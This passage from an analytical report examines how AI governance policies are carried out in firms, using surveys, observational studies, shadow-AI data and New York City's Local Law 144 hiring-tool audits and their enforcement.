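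Of these organisations, 87% had formal AI governance principles or policies, but only 22% of respondents said their governance worked effectively in practice. 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

These answers address the gap between policy and practice directly, but they are opinions. "Inconsistent execution" could describe a firm that missed one of 26 bias tests or one that missed 22. Still, executives have little reason to invent failings at their own firms, so the 76% who admitted to inconsistency or a significant gap are hard to dismiss.

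The survey also asked what most separates effective governance from ineffective governance. Collaboration between legal, technical and business teams was chosen by 68%, and adequate resources by only 6%. The AAA-ICDR Institute concludes that a lack of resources is not why companies fail to carry out their policies. That may be true of companies with $100 million in revenue, but it does not follow for a firm with 40 employees, where collaboration between departments may involve only two people. In the Gradient Flow survey, 40% of small organisations named lack of budget as an obstacle to AI governance, and 54% named pressure to get products to market quickly. These obstacles can overlap, since a vendor that skips a three-day test to meet a release date could truthfully name either one.

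### What respondents say and what they know

The wording of a question can change the result more than any real difference between firms. The Australian Index contains three figures that a writer could honestly report as the share of Australian organisations with AI rules. The highest is 94%, the share that reported having AI standards or guidelines in place. Respondents chose from a list that included Australia's AI Ethics Principles, a published set of ideals that a firm can claim to have "in place" merely by agreeing with them. Only 43% had standards or guidelines of their own. Among organisations using generative AI, 48% said they had a policy on it and communicated it to staff.

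Survey findings on AI strategy vary similarly. In the Index, 90% of organisations already using AI said they had an AI strategy tied to their business strategy. A few months later, Mediaweek's *Most Australian SMEs are adopting AI with no strategy* (2025) reported a survey for the company Decidr, which found that 76% of Australian businesses with 20 to 500 employees were using AI without a roadmap. The samples differ, since the Index included large organisations and interviewed only people who help to set AI strategy. Firms probably did not change enough between April and August to explain the gap.

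Many questions also fail to distinguish between doing something once and doing it regularly, so they can miss firms that start to follow a rule and then give up. The Index asks "Has your organisation done any of the following?" and includes reviewing data and algorithms for bias in the list. The CV-screening vendor that tested four releases and then stopped could truthfully answer yes. The start-up survey similarly asked whether a firm had "ever" acted on its principles.

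In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, report on a survey, run between October and December 2024, of 61 people who build or manage AI systems. When asked whether their organisation had any governance structures or policies to support diversity and inclusion in AI, 20% did not know. Someone who has never heard of a policy is probably not following it, but the policy may still exist.

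The paper also reports that 70% of respondents from companies with 1 to 50 employees said no such policy existed, which is inconsistent with its other figures. About 23 of the 61 respondents worked in companies of that size, so 70% would be about 16 people. But only 13% of all respondents, or about eight people, said there was no policy. Even if all eight worked in the smallest companies, they would make up only about 35% of that group. The question was also about diversity and inclusion, so respondents whose firms had a general AI policy could correctly answer no. The 70% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many small firms lack AI policies.

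Respondents have a reason to make their firms look better, while a sponsor that sells governance products gains from results that make firms look worse. The sponsor can emphasize such results without falsifying anything, by choosing which comparison to put in the headline, such as 75% of all firms against 36% of small ones. Recruiting can also skew results, because people who read an AI governance company's newsletter may work at firms that take governance unusually seriously. We can't assume that these opposing biases cancel out.

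### What companies disclose

Researchers can rely less on survey respondents by reading what companies publish. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) analyses 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The data come from public disclosures and, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, companies' survey responses. Investors use the data and can nominate companies for inclusion, so the results are weak evidence about small private firms.

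In this dataset, 43.7% of companies publicly communicate an AI strategy, 40% report oversight by the board or a committee, and 12.4% report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. Some 31% claim to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offer structured training with broad coverage. Most companies (72%) do not report any assessment of AI's impact.

Katie Fowler, a director at the Thomson Reuters Foundation, misstated that last result in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (2026), writing that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The data do not show this, because companies may conduct assessments without reporting them. If 28% of companies report an assessment, and their reports are true, the share that conduct one is between 28% and 100%. Elsewhere in the article, Fowler makes this distinction correctly for worker protection, writing that most companies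 either have no policy or do not publish one.

Fowler's earlier article, *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (2026), used a first group of 1,000 companies. Among those with an AI strategy, 76% reported oversight by management, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. Fowler took this as a sign of governance that exists only on paper. That may be right, since employees can hardly follow a policy they cannot read, but a company could also post its policy on an internal website without saying so publicly.

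The same mistake is even easier to make about small firms because they publish little about themselves. The CV-screening vendor whose engineer checks every release out of habit would appear in a disclosure dataset as having no policy, testing or oversight.

### Missing policies or unfollowed ones?

Among small firms in general, having no policy is probably more common than having one that nobody follows. In the Gradient Flow survey, 45% of small organisations did not report having a policy. *AI governance for CEOs*, from Vistage, a membership organisation for chief executives, found that about half had no policy in place, with about a quarter still developing one and another 27% not planning to. Neither survey used a random sample of small firms, but the results are similar.

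In the start-up survey, too, having no principles was more common than ignoring them. Fifty-eight firms had none. Of the 93 that had principles, more than half had given something up to follow them, so at most 46 could have been ignoring theirs, and probably fewer were.

The table shows the opposite pattern in larger organisations. Its last column contains three different measures, so it shows only roughly where the problem lies.

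| Survey | Firms | No policy or principles | Signs that a policy may go unfollowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessen and colleagues | AI start-ups, 36 employees on average | 36% | At most 29% had principles but had never acted on them at a cost |
| Gradient Flow | 500 employees or fewer | 45% | 19% to 55% had a policy but no governance role |
| AAA-ICDR Institute | Revenue of $100 million or more | 13% | 76% reported inconsistent execution or a significant gap |

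Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy Report 2026* (2026) found that large organisations in Ireland did not lead smaller ones in developing AI policies or in the maturity of their governance. The comparison between large and small firms may therefore depend on the country or on how a survey finds its respondents. Fifth Quadrant obtains a better sample for the National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026) by surveying at least 400 small and mid-sized Australian firms each month and weighting the answers by industry, state and number of employees. Adding a question about a specific rule and when staff last carried it out would provide much of the missing evidence on actual practice.

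Unfollowed policies are probably a larger share of the problem among small vendors than these averages suggest, because customers' questionnaires push vendors to write policies. The start-up survey dates from early 2021, before ChatGPT made AI policies a common request. None of the surveys shows how many vendors now have a policy they do not follow. Finding out requires more direct evidence of what employees do, such as surveys of their own AI use and observation inside firms.

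Policies may also become more common without any improvement in practice. If the 45% of small organisations without a policy copy a template to satisfy a customer, they may all end up with policies they don't follow. A survey that counts only policies would make this look like progress.

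## What happens to AI policies inside firms?

To learn what staff do with a policy day to day, someone has to watch them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues did this at a technology organisation between April and November 2023 for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). The organisation wanted all its teams to adopt "responsible AI" (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. It may be much larger than the CV-screening vendor, but it also had clients to satisfy.

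### Twenty-two hours in one organisation

The organisation's governance team had produced assessment templates, workflows and training modules for its AI governance framework, and had coached the data scientists who were meant to use them. The researchers sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They also spoke informally with two developers and interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists. In total, they gathered about 22 hours of observation.

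Staff largely ignored the assessment templates. One data scientist, filling in a related template on system design, completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them mandatory. Another team completed them only afterwards, to show clients that it complied.

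After several project meetings, Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist what concerns the project might raise, and the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and so to overlook risks such as privacy and safety in projects that didn't seem to involve race or gender.

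The developer's remark about mandatory templates suggests that part of the problem was a weak policy rather than a gap between policy and practice. If the templates were optional, people who ignored them broke no rule. Completing templates after the work was finished is a clearer failure, because an assessment is supposed to reveal possible harms while the team can still change the design. The client still receives a complete file, and would have to compare the date of each assessment with the dates of the work to notice the problem.

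The researchers studied one organisation and saw only meetings and working sessions, so they may have missed staff discussing fairness at their desks. The organisation did not allow recording, so the findings depend on the researchers' notes. But it had brought the researchers in to help improve its governance, which gave staff a reason to show more interest than usual while the researchers were there.

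### A test of harm stories

Nahar and colleagues had expected to improve the templates. After seeing how little staff cared about them, they tried to make developers care by showing them short stories about harm their own systems could cause. In one story, maintenance software detects that only one employee, David, uses a building's accessible lift, and starts delaying the lift's repairs. The lift later breaks down and traps him for hours. The researchers built a program around the language model GPT-4o to write many such stories and select those that were severe, concrete and surprising, which they called "sticky stories".

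They tested the stories on 29 practitioners. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, they advertised a study of how people evaluate machine learning, without emphasising ethics, and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI, though five still got through. Each participant completed two parts of an assessment of their own project, based on a Microsoft template, and listed the harms they could think of. Participants saw no stories during the first part. During the second, some saw sticky stories and the rest saw ordinary ones of similar length that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt.

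| Stories in the second part | Minutes spent, first part | Minutes spent, second part | Harms listed, first part | Harms listed, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.31 | 2.31 |

Participants who read sticky stories also thought of more kinds of harm. They added an average of 1.38 new categories, compared with 0.31 in the other group. One participant, who worked on code generation, had dismissed the whole subject and listed no harms in the first part. After reading the stories, the participant conceded that a tool could be biased against code not written in English.

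The difference between the groups is large, but it comes from a single session with a researcher present, and participants spent some of the extra time reading and discussing the stories. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. The three who had seen ordinary stories reported no comparable changes. This is weak evidence because so few people replied, and those who had changed something had more reason to answer.

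Without stories, participants on average spent between five and eight minutes on the first part and listed one or two harms, even though they had set aside about an hour and had no client waiting. Lack of time is unlikely to be the only reason assessments are thin. The participants did have little to lose from a poor answer, because nobody would use it to make a decision. Even so, a firm that gives its engineers another day for the form may get back the same few lines. By contrast, an engineer can run a bias test properly without imagining who might be harmed, provided that someone has specified the test well and set aside the three days.

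### More formal, but still short of time

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider picture. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on responsible AI in industry. Three of its authors also worked on the study by Nahar and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

The review found that the work has become more formal. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for fairness. Others discovered bias by accident or began informal checks after a casual chat with colleagues. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialist roles, established testing procedures, mandatory checklists and internal audits. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

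Training, support and time have not kept up. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies prioritise other AI development over responsible AI, and more than 120 find that even the people assigned to responsible AI often lack the necessary expertise. Start-ups have more difficulty than large technology companies. Their staff may recognise that they should test for bias, but the pressure to survive leaves little room for it. In regulated fields, including human resources, companies often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign people who know how to do it. The CV-screening vendor could easily end up in that position.

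When developers lack training, a policy-practice gap can turn into a means-ends gap, in which they follow the policy without achieving its purpose. In one of the reviewed studies, developers tried to remove bias by deleting data on people's sex. This often fails because other details, such as a career break or the name of a school, can reveal a person's sex. In another, developers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant. Such a team could truthfully tell a customer that it had followed a rule to "test for and reduce bias".

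Most of this evidence, including the complaints about time, is self-reported. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes people at work and asks them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. Some of the progress may reflect who was interviewed, since several recent studies drew on interviews with fairness specialists, who are likely to work where procedures exist.

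The two trends are compatible. The organisation Nahar and colleagues observed had a dedicated governance team and detailed templates, so an interviewer who spoke only to that team could have concluded that its governance was mature. Deng and colleagues themselves warn that new roles and documents can become "symbolic compliance", which satisfies a regulator without changing the product.

### Who can stop a release?

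When large technology companies began hiring AI ethics staff, many gave them little authority. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Coworkers were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff generally could not require changes before a launch. They had to persuade product managers, who decide what a team works on and when it releases the result.

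Product managers had launch dates to meet and were judged on figures such as revenue and monthly users. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any change threatened the schedule. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product instead. Frequent reorganisations (one intern had three bosses in three months) broke up the relationships that this kind of persuasion needs.

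A director at one company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and ethical problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His confidence resembles the good faith that, according to Meyer and Rowan, holds decoupled organisations together.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

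Ethics staff and engineers tended to see product managers as the people who decide, but product managers often disagreed. In a Google-funded study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. Some, usually in larger organisations, assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. Another said that promotions depended on shipping products. In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI looked like.

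About 80% of respondents had taken at least one step towards responsible use. The most common was protecting private data (47%), which a manager can often do alone. Fewer had done bias testing (30%) or adversarial testing (14%), which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Both usually require a team. This fits the earlier prediction that firms short of staff neglect the rules that take the most work.

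The survey also offers some evidence that policies matter. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices that Smith and colleagues examined, even after adjusting for the firm's size and industry. The strongest link was with adversarial testing, for which the odds were 14.44 times as high. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice up to 14 times more likely, but that treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of managers without a policy did such testing, the same odds ratio would mean that 43% of managers with a policy did it, which is less than nine times the percentage.

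The link does not show that policies cause good practice. The same person reported both the policy and the practice, and concern about AI risks may lead a firm both to write policies and to run tests. Still, such a consistent link would be surprising if most firms did not follow their policies.

In a vendor with 40 employees, responsibility is split among fewer people. The head of data science is responsible for the bias test and can hold back a release, an authority that the ethics staff in large companies lacked. But the head of data science probably also has to answer for a late release, and there may be nobody else in the firm who would notice a skipped test.

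### The rule about which AI tools staff may use

The most familiar AI rule for a deployer governs which tools staff may use and what information they may enter. It applies to everyone with a computer, while the other rules discussed so far bind a few specialists. Security specialists call the use of unapproved AI tools "shadow AI".

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed employees about their use of AI at work. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Among those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. Only about two in five employees said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know whether it did.

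Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. For example, 48% had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public tool. These figures include people who had done so only rarely. The answers were anonymous, but some people probably still hid what they had done.

Employees who worked under a policy reported more of this behaviour than those who did not.

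| Employer's position on generative AI | AI users who reported such behaviour |
|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% |
| Has a policy guiding its use | 56% |
| No policy | 33% |
| Employee does not know | 38% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that outright bans "may be ineffective", but the figures are weak evidence for this. The percentages cover only employees who use AI, so they leave out anyone who obeys a ban by not using AI at all. A ban can therefore show a higher percentage of rule-breaking than a guiding policy even when fewer people break the rules. For example, if a firm of 100 people bans generative AI, 60 of them might avoid AI altogether. If 67% of the other 40 break the rules, that is about 27 people. In a second firm of 100 with a guiding policy, if 80 people use AI and 56% of them break the rules, that is about 45 people.

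Restrictions do stop some people from using AI. The survey found that 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 14%, or about 4% of all employees, said one reason was that their employer had not approved or allowed the tools.

Policies and rule-breaking might occur together for other reasons. Firms may write policies because their staff already use AI heavily or handle sensitive data. People who have read a policy are also better able to recognise that they have broken it. So the survey shows that many people work around AI rules, but not that the rules make them behave worse.

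Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that IBM's latest annual data breach study covered 602 breached organisations. Of these, 35% had no AI governance policy and another 33% were still developing one. IBM sells security products, and organisations that have had a breach may have weaker controls than others.

According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* (2026), security incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% of the sample to 43% in a year. The share of organisations without a finished policy rose much less, from 63% to 68%, so a decline in policies cannot explain most of the increase. Employees may have used AI more, or employers may have become better at noticing incidents. Comparing incident rates in organisations with and without a policy would be more useful.

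Many organisations with an AI policy also do not regularly check whether staff follow it, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. In the previous year's edition, IBM (2025) found that only 34% of organisations with an AI governance policy regularly audited for unapproved AI.

None of these percentages is specific to small firms. A small deployer can check its own network logs, which may show visits to chatbot websites from office computers. These logs miss chatbot use on employees' own phones, and a record of a visit does not by itself show what someone pasted into the chatbot.

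### A hollow rule or an unworkable one?

Suppose the firm of 30 accountants writes down its rule about client records and approves a single AI tool. One evening, an accountant uses a personal chatbot account to summarise a client's lease. This breaks the rule, but one incident is not enough to tell whether the partners were ever serious about it.

The rule is unworkable if the approved tool cannot read scanned documents, the lease is a scan, and the accountant's request for a better tool has gone unanswered for six weeks. The partners may sincerely want to protect clients' data, but they have made it hard for staff to follow the rule and finish their work on time. The rule is hollow if the approved tool would have done the job, the partners use their own accounts too, and nobody has ever objected. The accountant may also never have seen the rule. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey,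 56% of employees who used AI said they had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

The pattern of violations can help distinguish these cases. If staff use unapproved tools only for scanned documents, the approved tool probably handles those documents badly. If they use them for everything, either the approved tool is generally poor or nobody takes the rule seriously. The firm can find out which by providing a tool that works well and seeing whether people switch.

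The survey found that higher earners were more likely than other employees to use AI in ways that broke policy. Higher earners probably include many of the people who are supposed to enforce these rules. If the partners ignore the rule, the junior accountants have little reason to think it applies to them.

An unworkable rule can also become hollow over time. The partners may have made an honest mistake in approving a tool that cannot read scans. But if a year after learning of the problem they have neither replaced the tool nor changed the rule, and are content for staff to keep finding their own solutions, they are keeping the rule to show to clients who ask for it.

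## What did New York City's audit law for hiring tools reveal?

Few firms let researchers watch their meetings, so most evidence about AI governance comes from what firms choose to say about themselves. A law can make them publish more, as New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) does for the kind of software the CV-screening vendor sells. It took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Researchers have since tried and failed to find out how many employers obey it, mainly because each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool.

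### What an employer has to do

The law places duties on employers and employment agencies. If an employer uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion, an independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool. The law places no duties on vendors. As Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work*, the city can regulate employers within its borders, but most vendors are probably based elsewhere.

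*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that the notice must tell candidates they can ask for a different selection process. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) notes that the employer has to agree only where another law requires an alternative, for instance for a disabled applicant.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, job advertisement or applicant. If the count is by tool, an employer that used one unaudited tool all year would owe at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500).

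The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. It applies only when the employer relies on that output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

An employer that interviews whoever scores highest on a CV-screening tool needs an audit, but one that gives the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight does not, even if both use the same tool. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt.

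### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 22.5% of women, the impact ratio for women is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75. American regulators use a rule of thumb, called the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The auditor must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

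Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.40, can comply by posting the result and then keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's lawmakers expected publicity to reduce bias, because job seekers could avoid biased tools and employers would want fairer ones.

For tools that score applicants, the law requires the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This test creates a means-ends gap because, like the CV-screening vendor's own test, it ignores the cut-off that employers use. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and 53% of the men and 47% of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.89, even if the ratio among those who get interviews is only 0.73, as it was for that vendor.

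### What 155 students found

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students in the study by Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for the documents that employers are supposed to provide. Eighteen employers (about 5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice about their use of a tool. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation that took part in the research, reported in its *New Research* that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the documents.

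The students could not see which employers used a covered tool, so the study does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, in which outsiders cannot treat a missing document as a violation because they cannot tell whether the rule applied. The term describes only what the public knows, since each employer has in fact either complied or not.

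Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and several can be true of the same employer. They have different legal consequences.

| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool for these decisions | No |
| It uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it has judged wrongly |
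| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends its notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be easy to find |

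Even the clear violations on this list are not all gaps between policy and practice. An employer that has never heard of the law probably has no written rule about auditing its tools. One waiting for an auditor may have a rule but be late in following it. One that keeps its results private has done the audit but skipped the required publication.

### Why there is no violation rate

To calculate a violation rate, researchers would need to know how many of the 391 employers had to publish an audit. If a fifth of them used covered tools, about 78 audits were due, and the 18 posted were about 23% of them. If three fifths did, about 235 were due, and the 18 were about 8%. If only those 18 employers used covered tools, every employer that had to post an audit did so.

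Surveys of AI use in hiring cannot show how many employers the law covers. They can count the employers that have bought scoring software, but whether the law applies also depends on how much weight each employer gives the score, so two employers could truthfully give the same survey answer and have different duties.

The calculation also assumes that all 18 employers had to publish. A cautious employer might post an audit when it didn't have to, perhaps because its lawyers were unsure about the definition. If six of the 18 did this, the rate in the first example would fall from 23% to about 15%.

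A later count of large companies has the same limitation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cited an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software. The difference between the two percentages is not a violation rate either, because such software often includes automated scoring, but a company can also use it just to store applications.

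### Why the published results look good

The audits that Wright and colleagues collected made the tools look fair. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in that collection's 13 distinct reports were above 0.8.

Employers with good results have more reason to publish them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 find at least one ratio below 0.8, which is low enough to raise concern. If half of the other 60 publish their audits but only one of the 40 does, the public sees 31 audits, of which 30 (97%) show no ratio below 0.8, compared with 60% of all the audits.

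Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios, but the tools may also select different groups at similar rates. Another possibility is that vendors, who know about the four-fifths rule, adjust their tools to keep the ratios above 0.8. The published audits cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what the unpublished ones contain.

Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim against the employer, which can cost far more than the city's penalty. No federal rule protects employers who publish results under a city law. An employer may also prefer not to commission an audit, since it cannot be forced to disclose a ratio that nobody has calculated. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance.

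### What 116 audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Employers posted the reports in different formats and in different parts of their websites. One report disappeared before the team had saved it properly. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool has improved or whether it was audited every year.

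Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

Many audits lacked information on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 400 say they are men, 400 say they are women, and 200 leave the question blank. Among those who answered, the tool selects 120 men (30%) and 104 women (26%), a ratio of 0.87. If the other 200 are half men and half women, and the tool selects 35 of those men and 10 of those women, the overall selection rates are 31% for men and 22.8% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.74. An audit based only on the people who answered would miss this drop. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

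Some audits also combined data without clearly explaining how. Pooling applicants from several employers can hide a low ratio at one of them. Other audits made questionable use of test data, which did not come from the tool's real use in hiring. The prescribed rates also often did not match how employers used the tools, as in the median score example.

Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the audits do not adequately evaluate bias. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also raised concerns in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They described the law's requirements as a minimum set of tests and identified problems while building software to automate them. Both work for Eticas.ai, an auditing company, so they have a commercial interest in more extensive testing.

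Many of these weaknesses may be legal. An employer could comply fully with the law and still publish an audit from which applicants learn little about their chances.

### Auditors who cannot get the data

Auditors need data to do better audits. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 and found "enormous practical and cultural challenges" in getting data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools.

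Part of the difficulty is that Local Law 144 regulates the employer, while the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. The employer hires the auditor, but if it asks the CV-screening vendor for records to audit, the law doesn't require the vendor to provide them. The vendor may fear revealing how its product works or information about other customers' applicants. The employer can press for access if its contract provides for it, or threaten to buy a different tool, but a small employer may not be able to do either.

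The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law requires auditors to be independent of the employer and to have no stake in the tool's success, but leaves much of the definition to the market. Some auditors wanted to help clients reduce bias, though the law requires them only to produce a report.

Under BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), the company under audit is responsible for keeping its documents free of misrepresentation, and BABL AI, as the auditor, gives an opinion on the company's assertions about its bias testing. BABL AI also notes that the field has no generally accepted auditing standards. Even a careful opinion can depend heavily on what the company provides. The client also pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in other industries.

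The interviews cover only part of this market. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some firms that had published audits declined. Some of the researchers had also commented publicly on the city's draft rules. Even so, their finding about data access is plausible because it follows from how the law divides responsibility.

### The agency that was supposed to check

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city agency enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective".

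The agency relied on complaints but received only two during the audit period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). To test how complaints were handled, the Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's public information line. About 75% of these calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

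Misrouted calls probably explain only a small part of the shortage of complaints. If three out of four real complaints had also been misrouted, the two received would mean about eight attempted in two years, still very few for a city of this size. The larger obstacle is that applicants rarely know that a tool scored their application, and almost never know how much weight the employer gave the score.

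The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. Nobody has ruled on these problems, and one company can have several, so the figure doesn't show how many companies may have broken the law.

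Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published audits. The agency's review therefore could not have found an employer that used a covered tool but had not published an audit.

The clearest gap between policy and practice in this case was inside the regulator. The agency had a written procedure for such reviews, the Enforcement Workbook, but DLA Piper reports that staff did not use it and did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when they decided whether companies had complied.

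Lack of capacity explains some of it. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of the agency, had told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city had given it no new resources to fill that gap. But the technology office had already advised the agency on the law's rules, so staff knew where to find expert help, and asking for it would have cost far less than hiring specialists.

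### The agency's reply and what followed

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had little evidence for judging compliance. It had received two complaints and checked 32 employers already known to have published audits.

The agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement. The agency promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had identified.

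Where employers have published nothing, these refusals matter more than the promises, because better complaint handling helps only if someone complains. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it permits proactive enforcement. The agency cited limited resources as its reason for relying on complaints.

The agency now has more resources. Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over as commissioner in January 2026. In May he told the City Council that the agency had an authorised staff of 561, the most in its history, although only 409 posts were filled (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He described a campaign of warning notices and many cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchisees, employment agencies and others, but he did not describe any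 of them as a case under Local Law 144.

Hiring tools remain on the city's agenda. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools and describes a new research division that will help the agency pursue complex investigations. In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside the agency. According to Hoodline, the office would take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties.

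A stronger agency could use its subpoena power to make a random sample of employers disclose which hiring tools they use and how much weight they give the scores, which students and academics cannot see. A few hundred answers would give the first real estimate of how many employers should have published an audit.

### Evidence about firms and evidence about the law

The small number of posted audits, the high impact ratios, and the near absence of complaints are mainly evidence about the law. All three could appear if most employers obey it, few use covered tools, and those tools work fairly. They could also appear if most employers with covered tools ignore the law, because those with bad results don't post them and applicants can't tell who is violating it.

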